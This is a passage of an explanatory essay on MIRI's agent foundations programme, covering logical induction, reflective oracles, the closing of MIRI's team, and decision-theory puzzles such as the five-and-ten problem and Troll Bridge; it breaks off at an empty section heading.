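The paper changed Open Philanthropy's view of MIRI. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years, compared with $500,000 the year before. It gave as a main reason a very positive review of the work on logical induction by an outstanding but unnamed machine learning researcher. Its advisers' combined opinions still left it sceptical, but it now saw a more robust case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".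 That judgement is about what the research might lead to, and three more years of funding would make little sense if the project were finished.

### A test case and a likely part

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wants a general theory of agency that would cover bacteria as well as people. In a discussion of his research plan with Garrabrant, he argued that MIRI's slow progress was only weak evidence that such a theory is hard to find, because MIRI had mainly aimed at something else for most of its history. He supported this by going through MIRI's old problems one at a time.

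Wentworth classed the grain of truth problem as a test case rather than part of the general theory of agency. It describes a system that is easy to prove things about, and researchers can compare several such systems to work out what agency is in general. Logical induction did sound to him like part of that theory. He meant the criterion, not the algorithm, and thought it would probably apply even to the bacterium *E. coli*. But he doubted that it would reveal much about a bacterium beyond what older coherence theorems already imply, and thought it was mainly interesting for agents that reason about themselves. He added that everything on his list was at least great work, and some of it brilliant.

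Garrabrant thought that reasoning about oneself might be more central to agency than Wentworth allowed. He suggested that Wentworth should learn at least as much from MIRI's lack of progress as if MIRI had spent half as long on exactly Wentworth's problem. That would still be limited evidence, since he estimated that MIRI had averaged about four publicly visible researchers in the field over a decade. Wentworth accepted that he would have followed a path much more like MIRI's if he had expected self-reference to be the main obstacle, but he expected self-reference to become far easier once someone had worked out the simpler foundations.

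Another participant asked Wentworth whether solving all of MIRI's problems at once would count as progress on the general theory. He said it would, because he didn't think anyone could solve them without finding much of that theory. If someone proposed a solution without that theory, he would be suspicious and expect it to fail in practice.

Wentworth's classification concerns what the problems are for, so it does not affect the theorems about reflective oracles. It does give researchers a reason other than failure to stop working on reflective oracles, since they can set a test case aside once they have learned what they can from it. By contrast, logical induction's lead author spoke of MIRI's "lack of progress" in the field as a whole, which suggests he did not believe he had solved one of its main problems.

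### A verdict from a co-author of both results

Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote the papers on both results, called MIRI's agent foundations agenda "unambiguously a failed project" after MIRI closed the team. She was judging it by the ambitious goal of MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted philosophical analyses that people could turn into working programs, with adequate answers within years or decades. He started from formal ideas such as Bayesian probability and expected utility, which left questions open, including how to apply something like Bayesian reasoning to mathematics. MIRI recruited mathematicians and computer scientists to fill the gaps. Taylor counts logical induction as progress, but says the group never came close to completing the whole agenda. She had thought failure likely since about 2017, when secrecy inside MIRI increased.

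Taylor considered several explanations of the failure. The philosophy may have been mostly right but the plan to complete it with a small technical team wrong, or the philosophy may have needed a different starting point. The writer David Chapman argues more broadly that the judgement people use to choose and adapt formal systems can't itself be made formal. Taylor thought the failure gave his view some support but didn't establish it.

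In the discussion that followed, one participant agreed that MIRI's programme had failed but objected to drawing conclusions from this about the ideas behind it. He or she argued that the attempt to reduce reasoning to mathematics is at least as old as the Turing machine, and that one institute's failure to solve every open problem in about ten years can't refute it. Another thought that a team of about ten people had done far better than anyone should have expected. A third questioned whether MIRI had ever set out to solve philosophical problems for their own sake. Taylor answered that decision theory and logical uncertainty are philosophical problems whatever the motive for studying them, and that very few people were still working on them. She wrote that some might be solved in several decades.

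The objection is fair, because a team's closing is evidence about money and confidence and can't show that an idea is wrong. But it doesn't support the claim that logical uncertainty is solved. Taylor, who helped find the central argument for logical induction, still lists logical uncertainty among the problems that too few people are working on.

### Why MIRI closed the team

MIRI moved its main effort away from agent foundations long before it closed the team. In its 2024 account of its strategy, MIRI says it began focusing on agent foundations in 2013 and shifted in 2017–2020 to new alignment projects that relied heavily on engineering. Garrabrant, Demski and others kept working on the older problems.

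In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it had become increasingly pessimistic that humanity would solve the alignment problem soon enough. It had relatively more hope that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development, so it made public communication and policy its priority. Two months later, MIRI (2024) announced that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of June because Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had come to doubt that this type of work would give significant results "within the relevant timeframes" as AI advanced. The leadership had also considered changing the team's focus or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" in the announcement but did not claim that the team had fully solved any of its problems.

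A reader questioned this explanation. MIRI was now calling for a long halt to AI development, and the point of a halt is to gain time for research, so the reader asked why MIRI would not support the research that most needed time. A staff member replied in the comments on MIRI's (2024) newsletter that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders lacked "enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, although he himself thought it did more good than harm. The leaders' doubts therefore seem to have been about more than a lack of time, and closer to Dewey's, though neither the announcement nor the reply explains them.

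Not all of the researchers chose to stop. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he had been out of a job for over a month. He was returning to his research even though he had no funding yet. Supporters set up a small organisation, AFFINE, to seek money for several former members, but it raised relatively little.

### Clarity instead of components

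Defenders of the programme object that critics like Dewey judge it by the wrong product. On one account, the algorithm matters because it proves that some reasoner can meet the criterion, and nobody should expect to build an AI system with a logical induction module inside. The criterion matters because it makes precise the worry that an AI system might get permanently stuck in a bad pattern of belief. It defines such a pattern as one that an efficient trader could exploit forever, so one can ask whether a given system avoids it, even if that system is a neural network that looks nothing like a market.

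This answers the complaint that the algorithm is too slow, but not Dewey's doubt about application. The criterion allows nonsense over any finite period, so no finite record of a system's behaviour could show whether the system meets it. Someone would have to prove it from the system's design, which looks difficult for trained neural networks because nobody understands them well enough.

In *Agent foundations*, Altair gives a different defense of the research. He doesn't run experiments because he doesn't think the field lacks data. He compares the field to the theory of computation, which Turing worked out in 1936 by finding the right definitions, before anyone had built a general-purpose computer. He thinks that what matters about agents, as with computation, doesn't depend on what they are made of.

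In a reply to Altair, a critic argued that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea that turned out to have a neat formal definition. The critic said that most elegant mathematics never finds a practical use and that people notice only the exceptions. The critic added that humans and current AI models are available as test cases, and that how closely either resembles the theory's agents is a factual question. Another participant listed concepts that came largely from thought, including information theory and Einstein's account of simultaneity. The critic replied that scientists trusted such ideas only after checking them against experiments.

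The critic's point bears on what counts as "solved". Garrabrant and colleagues had themselves said it was unclear what a satisfactory solution would look like. If researchers can't test a definition against anything outside the theory, they have to rely on their own sense of whether it removed their confusion, and that sense differs between researchers.

Cole Wyeth, lead author of the sequel on reflective oracles, argues that research on agent foundations remains essential because engineering alone hasn't made even current AI models robust or supplied the missing concepts. Yet he thinks logical uncertainty is less of an obstacle now than it once seemed. MIRI had expected advanced AI to begin as a program that people understood and that rewrote its own code. Such a program would have to trust a successor whose computations it could specify but not predict, so a theory of logical uncertainty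 looked indispensable. But an AI system made of trillions of opaque numbers would be more likely to train a successor than to rewrite itself.

Wyeth thinks uncertainty about a trained network is much like ordinary scientific uncertainty. He imagines a neuroscientist who has perfect recordings of someone's brain but too little computing power to analyse them in time, so she works from a summary. For practical purposes, she is in the same position as a colleague with cruder instruments. Similarly, engineers can run a network on any input they choose, but they don't know which inputs it will receive. Wyeth also believes the general problem of logical uncertainty is intractable, about as hard as the great open questions of complexity theory, so researchers should pick out only the parts they need. He warns that older problems that now seem irrelevant may only have become harder to see, because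 deep learning lets people build capable systems without understanding them.

Wyeth's argument gives researchers a respectable reason to leave logical uncertainty alone, and it is the opposite of believing that the problem is solved.

### What the authors did next

Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, which covers 2013 to 2016, is a first-hand account and so should be among the best evidence of the researchers' motives. In 2014 he set himself a challenge he called the Benford test, which uses a sequence of numbers so large that nobody could compute their first digits. By a well-known statistical pattern, about 30% of those digits should be 1s, so a good reasoner should give each digit about a 30% chance of being a 1. By March 2015 he had an algorithm that passed, which he described as "hacky and ugly". He soon noticed that its probability for a single sentence might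 never settle on a value. Demski had a method whose probabilities did settle, so Garrabrant set out to find an algorithm that passed the test and also had this property.

In February 2016, while walking to work, Garrabrant saw that both properties were special cases of the condition that became the logical induction criterion. Taylor was the first to suggest using continuity, as in the work on reflective oracles, and he and Garrabrant proved the main result the same day. Garrabrant writes that he knew he was probably about to reach his goal of the previous ten months. That goal was to combine the two properties, which is much narrower than a full theory of logical uncertainty.

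His dates also show that public statements can be an unreliable guide to what researchers believed. In April 2016, MIRI still described the two subproblems as separate and unsolved, two months after Garrabrant and Taylor had found the core of a method that handled both. He says that for much of that time the group wasn't sure whether it wanted to make logical induction public.

The history ends there and doesn't explain why anyone chose the problems they worked on later. Garrabrant and Demski seem not to have considered logical uncertainty closed, since the survey of embedded agency they published next still listed it as an open problem. Garrabrant told Wentworth that the field's attention had moved from self-reference to embeddedness and then to abstraction, and that in his mind these flowed together. It sounds as if he was following the same question into new areas. Soares left because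 he had lost hope of significant results in time.

The record for reflective oracles is more ambiguous. Leike and Taylor announced a full solution to the grain of truth problem in 2016, but the proof that the first paper lacked did not appear until August 2025, in their paper with Wyeth and Hutter. They may well have thought the problem solved in the meantime, but neither has given this in print as a reason for working on other things. Wentworth also considered the grain of truth problem only a test case.

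A lack of publications from MIRI is especially hard to interpret. An employee answering questions about MIRI's fundraiser (MIRI, 2025) said that the institute had years earlier begun keeping research private by default, for fear of speeding up dangerous AI. MIRI could therefore have unpublished work on either problem, and we can't tell from a gap in its publications when its researchers stopped thinking about them. The same employee, giving a personal opinion, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

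## Whether an answer that cannot be run counts as a solution

Neither logical induction nor reflective oracles provide a program worth running. Critics count this against both results, while defenders point out that logical induction is computable and reflective oracles are nearly so. Computability only means that some program would eventually produce the answer. A user would also want to know whether the program finishes in a feasible time, how fast its errors shrink, and whether an approximation that needs less computation would keep the properties that made the answer attractive.

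| | Logical induction | Reflective oracles |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm exists | Yes | Not an ordinary one, but for some oracles a program's guesses eventually settle |
| It runs in feasible time | No | No |
| Its errors shrink at a known rate | No computable rate covers all theorems | No computable rate exists |
| A useful approximation exists | Hoped for, not shown | Guesses come arbitrarily close, but nobody can tell how close |

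### Why a logical inductor is slow

Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for their algorithm. They call the running time "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries prices, and they describe the speed of logical inductors in general as "abysmal". Two steps are especially slow. To keep each trader within its budget, the algorithm works out the trader's possible losses in every plausible world, and 50 unsettled sentences can allow 2⁵⁰ worlds, or about a quadrillion. To set prices, it tries one list of fractions after another until it finds one that leaves the merged trader almost nothing to gain.

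A better algorithm might save some of this work, but it could not run in polynomial time. Suppose a program could compute each day's prices in polynomial time, and let χₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. An efficient trader could run the program, compute the price in advance and so determine whether χₙ is true. It would buy a share if χₙ is true and sell one if it is false, gaining at least 50 cents either way. By waiting for each proof before trading again, it would never risk more than 50 cents. The rule that orders must change continuously with prices doesn't stop this trader, because the trader fixes its order beforehand. The trader would therefore exploit the market, so any reasoner that meets the criterion must be slower than all the traders it guards against.

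The guarantees also set no date by which prices must be close to their limits, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program could compute such dates. Suppose a program f took any sentence and margin of error, and returned a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. Anyone could then find out whether a sentence φ is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking φ's price against smaller and smaller margins. If φ is a theorem, the search finds a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, so the price eventually falls outside some margin after the day f returned for it, which shows that φ has no proof. But no program can decide whether every sentence of arithmetic is a theorem, so f cannot exist.

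This result rules out a single timetable for all theorems, but not every kind of bound. The published algorithm puts a very loose limit on each trader's winnings, which also limits how often a trader can profit from underpriced theorems, but this limit doesn't give a date by which the underpricing ends. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time spent on each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to settle, but they leave its size as an open problem.

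### Two schedules for the digits of π

How accurately a logical inductor must predict the digits of π depends on how quickly the questions move through them. On one fast schedule, the nth question asks for the digit at position A(n, n), where A is the Ackermann function. A(4, 4) already has more digits than the universe has atoms. Traders cannot compute such a digit by day n, so if they also find no pattern in these digits, the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies applies and the inductor's probability for each of the ten possible values approaches 10%.

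On a slow schedule, the nth question asks for the nth digit after the decimal point. A simple program can compute that digit in about n² steps, so an efficient trader has time to do it on day n. The sentences "the first digit is 1", "the second digit is 4", "the third digit is 1" and so on form an efficiently generated list of theorems, so by the theorem on provability induction, the price of the true digit must approach $1. If the market stayed at 10 cents, any trader who did the calculation could make 90 cents a share.

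The same theorem also covers somewhat faster schedules. A program can list the digits at positions n² or 10n³ + 3 in polynomial time, so for large enough n the inductor must assign high probability to the correct values of those digits by day n. On day 1,000, position n² is the millionth digit, but we can't tell from the theorem whether 1,000 is large enough.

Critics consider this far too much to ask of a limited reasoner. Someone who has looked at a few thousand digits of π learns that they seem random, and gives each possible value of a later digit a 10% chance until there is a reason to calculate that digit. The critics agree that an intelligent reasoner should notice that every decimal digit of 1/3 is a 3, but they don't regard the digits of π as a similar pattern, because the only known way to predict them is to calculate them. The criterion treats both cases the same way, since it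 covers any list of theorems that a polynomial-time program can write down.

For a single list, the requirement is defensible. A reasoner that has time to calculate a digit, and loses money if it doesn't, has little reason to answer 10%. But the criterion covers every such list at once, including the digits of e and √2 and the answers to countless questions the reasoner will never need. Even a trader that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on day n counts as efficient, although that is already 10¹⁰⁰ steps on day 10. A limited reasoner has to ignore most of the questions it could answer, and the criterion doesn't allow this.

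### Weaker traders

An obvious remedy is to protect the market against fewer traders. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their construction doesn't depend on polynomial time. It needs only a deductive process and a way to list the traders, so their proof already shows that there is a market that no linear-time trader can exploit, where linear time means at most some fixed multiple of n steps on day n. They add that such a market would lack some properties of a full logical inductor, but they don't work out which.

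This would help only modestly with the digits of π. The known methods of finding the nth digit take somewhat more than linear time, so on day n the market might price each possible value of the nth digit at 10 cents. But a trader that needs about m² steps to reach digit m can bet on the thousandth digit by day 1,000,000, and in the long run the market would have to keep up. It would have more time for each answer, but its prices would still have to reflect everything that is easy to compute. By much the same argument as before, it would still be slower than its traders.

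Another proposal is to admit only simple traders, or at least to list the simplest first. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that behaves in the same way. The hope is that the reasoner would then learn only patterns with a compact description. No one has yet proved theorems about this idea, and it faces two difficulties. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so an algorithm would need a substitute, such as the length of each trader's program as written. And a program that calculates the digits of π is only a few lines long, so the restriction would still admit traders that bet on those digits and would keep the requirement that critics want to remove. A measure that also counted running time might do better.

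Dropping the traders at the end of the list doesn't work either. The algorithm already gives them tiny weights, but if a trader gains one cent a year, its total gains still grow without limit, so ignoring it forever would violate the criterion. This makes logical inductors hard to approximate, because an approximation has to leave something out.

Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest hiding prices from the traders and letting them sample answers from the market's probabilities instead, but they prove nothing about this version. A related theory, in which bounded agents bid on actions, is more about choice than belief.

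### Guesses that may always change

Reflective oracles face a more basic difficulty, because no ordinary program can compute one. Wyeth and colleagues distinguish several weaker kinds of computability. If a number is estimable, a program can calculate it to any precision chosen in advance, as with π. If it is lower semicomputable, the program's estimates approach it only from below, so each is a lower bound, but the user doesn't know how far off it is. If it is limit-computable, the estimates may move up or down, and the user knows only that they converge. Wyeth and colleagues describe this as approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision".

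A yes-or-no guess of this last kind may change any finite number of times before it settles. In a milder case, someone wants to know how many of the first 1,000 programs on a list ever stop, so they run all of them side by side and guess the number that have stopped so far. The guess changes at most 1,000 times and is eventually right. But even if it has stayed at 611 for a billion steps, another program may stop on the next step, and there is no general way to find out whether one ever will.

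Leike and colleagues' search for a reflective oracle is less well behaved because it retracts answers whenever it backtracks. At stage 10, each of the first ten questions has 1,025 possible answers, so there are about 10³⁰ possible tables of answers. A single table can have up to 121 million refinements for stage 11. An answer that has lasted 50 stages can be retracted at the next because of a program the search had not yet examined. The number of possible tables limits how often the answers can change, but not how long the search may go between changes.

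An agent that has to act by noon can use the answers it has by then, but it can't tell whether they are final. Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because answers that have stayed the same for a long time may still change. The theorems on convergence to equilibrium cover players who use the final answers, not players who stop the search early. When Wyeth and colleagues write that programs can approximate their solution "arbitrarily closely", they mean that the guesses converge, not that a user can tell how close they are.

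Here too, no program can compute a stage by which each answer is within a given margin of its final value. If one could, an ordinary program could estimate the oracle, and therefore every environment that programs can describe using the oracle. But those environments always include some that no ordinary program can estimate.

Even this weak kind of approximation depends on the choice of oracle. In a paper posted online in 2025, Wyeth and colleagues report that some reflective oracles are limit-computable and others are not. When programs run forever, an oracle can fill in their missing probabilities so that they encode any infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. There are far more such sequences than programs, so most of the sequences are not limit-computable, and neither is an oracle that encodes one of these. Programs that consult a reflective oracle can produce every probability distribution that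 an ordinary program can estimate, whichever oracle they use. Whether any other distributions can be produced with every reflective oracle is an open question.

### A small program that must predict a large one

One case remains unsolved even if slow algorithms are acceptable. Suppose an agent considers every hypothesis of up to l bits and runs each for up to t steps. There are roughly 2^l hypotheses, so the agent needs about 2^l·t steps. Some of these hypotheses should describe a world that contains the agent or a rival with the same design. Such a hypothesis has only t steps to produce useful predictions about a computation that takes about 2^l·t steps.

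With l = 20 and t = 1,000, a program that runs for a thousand steps has to describe an agent that runs for about a billion. Doubling t doubles both figures, so the ratio between them stays the same, while each extra bit of hypothesis length doubles the ratio. The agent can't solve the problem by simulating itself, so it needs a way to draw conclusions about a large computation using a much smaller one.

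The theory of reflective oracles avoids this difficulty by assuming that a program can query an oracle for the probabilities of another agent's actions, however long that agent's calculations take. A weak agent with an oracle can therefore predict a much stronger one, but the theory doesn't explain how a weak agent could do so without an oracle.

An agent could also leave itself out of its model and predict only the things it cares about, such as a room's temperature, from their past values. This fails if the agent's own code affects those things, for example by telling it to open the window on the first warm day of the year. The agent could foresee the resulting drop in temperature if it reasoned about its code, but by extrapolating alone it would learn of the drop only after opening the window.

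Logical induction gets closer to an answer, since its prices come to reflect patterns in the outputs of programs too slow to run. But the guarantee holds only eventually, over an endless list of questions, and an agent facing a rival may need to predict one decision within the next minute. The inductor is also slower than its traders, so it would not fit inside one of the agent's own hypotheses.

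### Explaining without running

Defenders reply that a theory can explain something without being a program to run. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical induction should be compared to Solomonoff's method rather than to belief propagation, a practical algorithm for calculating with networks of probabilities. Nobody can run Solomonoff's method, but machine learning commonly uses its basic recipe of consulting many experts, rewarding those that predict well and penalising complicated ones. This shows that practical methods can resemble an ideal one, though it doesn't show that engineers got the recipe from Solomonoff.

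Garrabrant and colleagues hope for a similar recipe for logical uncertainty, but one in which the experts don't have to predict anything. If φ and "not not φ" have different prices, a trader can profit from the difference, and so help to remove it, without knowing what φ means. Garrabrant and colleagues also expect that a shortcut will be easier to make reliable if engineers can relate it to an ideal method that provably works.

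Some defenders go further and expect practical reasoners to come close enough to the criterion for many of its lessons to apply. This is an intuition for now, since no theorem establishes how close they must come. One sceptic compared ignoring the computation a theory requires to ignoring drag when designing a vehicle.

Demski limited the defence when he conceded to Kosoy that people can't be judging unproved statements this way. He concluded that there is still something left to understand. A mathematician can form a sensible opinion of a new conjecture in an afternoon, with a brain of fixed size and no market of all possible traders. Logical induction gives a standard for judging such opinions in the long run, but it doesn't explain how the mathematician forms them.

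In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) treats bounded rationality as a separate problem. He calls it "very hard", because a complete solution would be something like the best possible program for a given machine, and even an approximate one would seem to solve artificial intelligence in practice. He tried to imagine a version of AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a limited reasoner, but concluded that AIXI has too much computing power for this to be informative. AIXI never needs a calculator or scratch paper, so it can't show how a limited agent should use them.

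According to Wyeth, the best current proposals for assigning probabilities to the results of computations beat every polynomial-time method but take exponential time. He finds infra-Bayesianism more promising because it aims for algorithms with provably good properties. But he suspects that this approach involves a lot of tinkering, and a superintelligent system could have tinkered further than its designers.

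He has chosen to work on how an embedded agent with unlimited computing power should act, which he tentatively calls the "easier" problem. He admits that this may not be a well-defined question, because any agent inside a limited universe is limited too, so he risks building a "theory of nothing". One could study ever larger agents and see what their behaviour approaches, but the result might depend on whether the agent's computing power grows faster than its environment's. Still, he thinks some difficulties of embedded agents have little to do with computing power, such as the possibility that the environment will corrupt the agent's code.

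If Wyeth is right to separate the problems, reflective oracles could fully answer the one he chose without helping a program that runs for t steps predict an agent that runs for 2^l·t steps. Demski and Garrabrant would still consider the result incomplete, because they think being smaller than the world is part of what makes an agent embedded.

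## Whether logical inductors can be used to make decisions

A logical inductor only produces probabilities, so an agent that uses one still needs a rule for turning those probabilities into actions. Researchers tried the obvious rule soon after the 2016 paper, and it failed in ways that more computing power doesn't fix.

### The five and the ten

The simplest agent follows evidential decision theory. Each day, it uses the inductor to estimate its expected utility conditional on taking each available action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent's code determines its choice, but the inductor can still be uncertain about that choice because the agent hasn't finished running the code.

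The conditional probabilities come from ordinary prices. Suppose "the agent takes the 10" costs 20 cents and "the agent takes the 10 and wins" costs 15 cents. The probability of winning, given that the agent takes the 10, is 15/20, or 75%. A trader who thinks this is too low can buy one share of the longer sentence and sell three quarters of a share of the shorter one, which costs nothing overall. If the agent takes the 10, the trader gains 25 cents if the agent wins and loses 75 cents if it doesn't. If the agent does something else, both shares are worthless and the trader neither gains nor loses money.

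*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) showed how void bets can mislead the agent. Each day the agent can take 5 or 10, and its utility is the amount divided by ten. It takes 5 if the inductor expects more utility from that choice, and otherwise takes 10. It should learn to take 10.

Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's money. It bets, correctly, that taking the 5 would give a utility of 0.5 and, falsely, that taking the 10 would give about 0. No other trader has enough money to move these prices much, so the agent takes the 5. Because the agent doesn't take the 10, the trader's bets about the 10 are void, so it loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day. A trader that correctly values the 10 at 1 can bet against the first trader, but those bets are void too, so it never earns the money it would need to correct the price. The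 agent therefore takes the 5 forever, and no trader exploits the market.

This is consistent with the theorem on provability induction. The theorem requires the price of "if the agent takes the 10, its utility is 1" to approach $1, because that sentence is easy to prove. But the price of "the agent takes the 10" approaches zero. Suppose that price has fallen to 0.1 cents, and "the agent takes the 10 and its utility is 1" costs 0.001 cents. The provable sentence then costs 99.9 cents, but the conditional probability that the utility is 1, given that the agent takes the 10, is only 1%. The criterion forces both small prices towards zero but doesn't fix the ratio between them.

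Sam Eisenstat replied that ideas about provability can repair this example. The repaired inductor obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" exactly, and gives probability 1 to anything already proved. Once it has a proof that the 10 is worth 1, it must give probability 0 to taking the 10 and getting any utility other than 1. The expected utility of the 10 is then exactly 1, however unlikely the agent is to take it.

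The repair works only if the agent can prove what each action would lead to. An agent choosing a chess move usually can't prove how the game would end, so it has to generalise from experience, and it has no experience of moves it never makes. Eisenstat said that such cases were the real motivation for the work and would need new ideas.

Garrabrant's example shows that some logical inductors fail this way, but not that most do. A reader asked whether the rich trader was representative, and suggested giving other traders enough money to keep the probability of every action above some minimum. Eisenstat answered that this would not make the rich trader lose money, because its bets stay void unless the agent sometimes takes the action. He defended using a worst case by saying that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely. He expected such failures to correspond to real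 problems in very capable agents, but called the question difficult.

### Exploring at random

The usual way to make an agent learn about neglected actions is to force it to try them. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any action to which the inductor assigns a probability below a small threshold ε. The inductor can therefore never assign a near-zero probability to the agent taking the 5, because the agent would then take it. The agent ends up taking the 5 at most about a fraction ε of the time and the 10 otherwise.

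Exploration can be dangerous. With ε at 1%, an agent that makes a thousand decisions may take a disastrous action about ten times. Garrabrant thought a more serious problem was that exploration gives the agent a second possible reason for an action. It may take the 5 because the 5 looks best or because the exploration rule requires it, and other agents may be able to predict one kind of choice but not the other.

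He illustrated this with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which an agent does better if a predictor expects it to pass up a small gain. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent. If P(5) is the inductor's probability that the agent takes the 5, the agent's utility is

(amount taken + 100 · P(5)) / 1,000

The agent gains a little by taking the 10 but much more if the predictor expects it to take the 5. With ε at 1%, the possible utilities are roughly these:

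| | Agent usually takes the 5, so P(5) = 99% | Agent usually takes the 10, so P(5) = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| It takes the 5 today | 0.104 | 0.006 |
| It takes the 10 today | 0.109 | 0.011 |

Whichever it usually takes, the agent finds that taking the 10 earns it an extra 0.005. The inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so P(5) is the same on exploratory days as on the days around them. The agent therefore learns that its choice doesn't affect the prediction, which is true of a single exploratory choice but false of its habit. It settles on the 10 and earns about 0.011 a day instead of 0.104.

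The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to predict the agent and copy it. Suppose both start by cooperating. The opponent doesn't foresee the agent's occasional random defections, so these get the agent a better outcome and it learns to defect more often. The opponent then learns to expect defection and defects too, but to the agent this looks unrelated to its own choices.

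### A fact the agent can't unlearn

A stronger predictor that could foresee the exploration would remove this difficulty, because exploratory choices of the 5 would then earn the large reward. Garrabrant's other obstacle remains even with such a predictor. Each day there is a hidden bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent knows the bit, but the predictor doesn't. The predictor can work out exactly what the agent would do for either value. If Q is its probability that the agent takes the 5 when b = 0, the agent's utility is

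(amount taken + b · 100 · Q) / 1,000

The large reward is available only when the bit is 1, but it depends on what the agent would have done if the bit had been 0. Ignoring exploration, the agent has four policies:

| Choice when b = 0 | Choice when b = 1 | Utility when b = 0 | Utility when b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |
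| 5 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.0550 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |

The best policy is to take the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1. But an agent that already knows the bit is 0 can't receive the large reward, so it takes the 10. If it knows the bit is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done had the bit been 0, so it also takes the 10. It earns 0.010 on average, less than a fifth of what the best policy earns.

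Garrabrant argued that this situation is common despite the artificial set-up. If people answer every question when they have nothing to hide, refusing to answer reveals that they have a secret. If they sometimes decline even with nothing to hide, they accept a small social downside but can keep secrets better. Poker players face the same problem when they decide how to play weak hands. The failure also makes the agent unstable. Before it learns the bit, it would want to commit to the best policy, so it would have a reason to replace its own way of making decisions.

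A Bayesian agent can avoid the problem by being updateless. Its current beliefs are its prior plus its evidence, so it can set the evidence aside and use the prior to compare policies. A logical inductor has no such prior. When a proof arrives, some traders gain money and others lose it, which changes the prices of many other sentences. Going back to an earlier day's prices would discard everything else the inductor had worked out since then, and the criterion allows early prices to be nonsense. Garrabrant wrote that nobody knew how to combine updatelessness with logical uncertainty, and that one attempt to give inductors a usable prior had not worked for this purpose.

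### The troll under the bridge

Eisenstat's repair has the agent treat proofs as certain, and he also found a puzzle in which that certainty causes trouble. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski describes the puzzle: an agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. The agent gets a utility of 10 for crossing safely, 0 for staying put and −10 if the bridge blows up. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic, the theory the agent reasons with, is inconsistent.

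The argument uses Löb's theorem. If Peano arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. The agent looks for proofs about what each action would lead to and takes the action with the highest provable utility. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing gives −10, and I cross anyway.
2. I would cross only if I had also found a proof that crossing gives 0 or 10.
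3. Those proofs contradict each other, so arithmetic is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
4. So if it is provable that crossing gives −10, crossing does give −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing gives −10.

The agent therefore doesn't cross the bridge. Demski objects to its reasoning, in which it becomes certain that crossing would end in disaster, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to the choice itself, since an agent that relies only on proofs can't prove that its own logic is consistent.

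An agent that weighs probabilities can still refuse to cross, even though it can treat inconsistency as a small risk. Demski considers one that gives probability 0 to anything refutable and follows a "chicken rule", which makes it immediately take any action it is certain it won't take. The rule stops the agent from rejecting an action just because it has proved that it won't take it. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule. If the agent could prove that crossing gives −10, only the chicken rule could make it cross, so crossing would give −10. The agent can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing gives −10, and it refuses to cross. It would refuse even if the explosion gave only −0.000001, because it is certain that crossing would cause the explosion and never weighs that against the 10 it could gain.

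Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also counts exploration as a bad reason to cross. A logical inductor agent that explores may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops. Demski reports this result without proving it. *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion more tentatively. A logical inductor that assigns 100% probability to a statement as soon as it is proved, which is close to what Eisenstat proposed for the five-and-ten problem, probably ends up refusing to cross. A standard logical inductor also appears able to fail.

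A reader thought the agent's reasoning could sound sane. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Demski agreed that this isn't obviously pathological, but compared it to rejecting a chess move by assuming that only a fool would play it and that a fool would play the rest of the game badly. A player who does this may reject a good move. Players have to work out where a move leads before deciding whether it is foolish.

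A learner that doesn't reason about proofs can pass if it starts out optimistic, because it crosses, finds that nothing bad happens and keeps crossing. Demski therefore sees the puzzle as a problem for agents that use logic. Such agents seem to need something like the chicken rule to avoid proofs that reject good actions, but the rule leads to another such proof. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) identifies two easy escapes. An agent can tie its beliefs less closely to its proofs, or it can use a separate account of what would happen if it acted differently, instead of conditioning on the action. Demski wanted a solution that still gave probability 1 to everything proved.

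The puzzle is a fair test of a theory meant to explain how an agent should reason about itself, although an agent may never meet such a troll and Demski allows that the puzzle may be too hard. Logical inductors handle self-referential sentences well when they only have to assign probabilities to them, but the same ability causes trouble when the agent acts on those probabilities.

### Auctioning each decision

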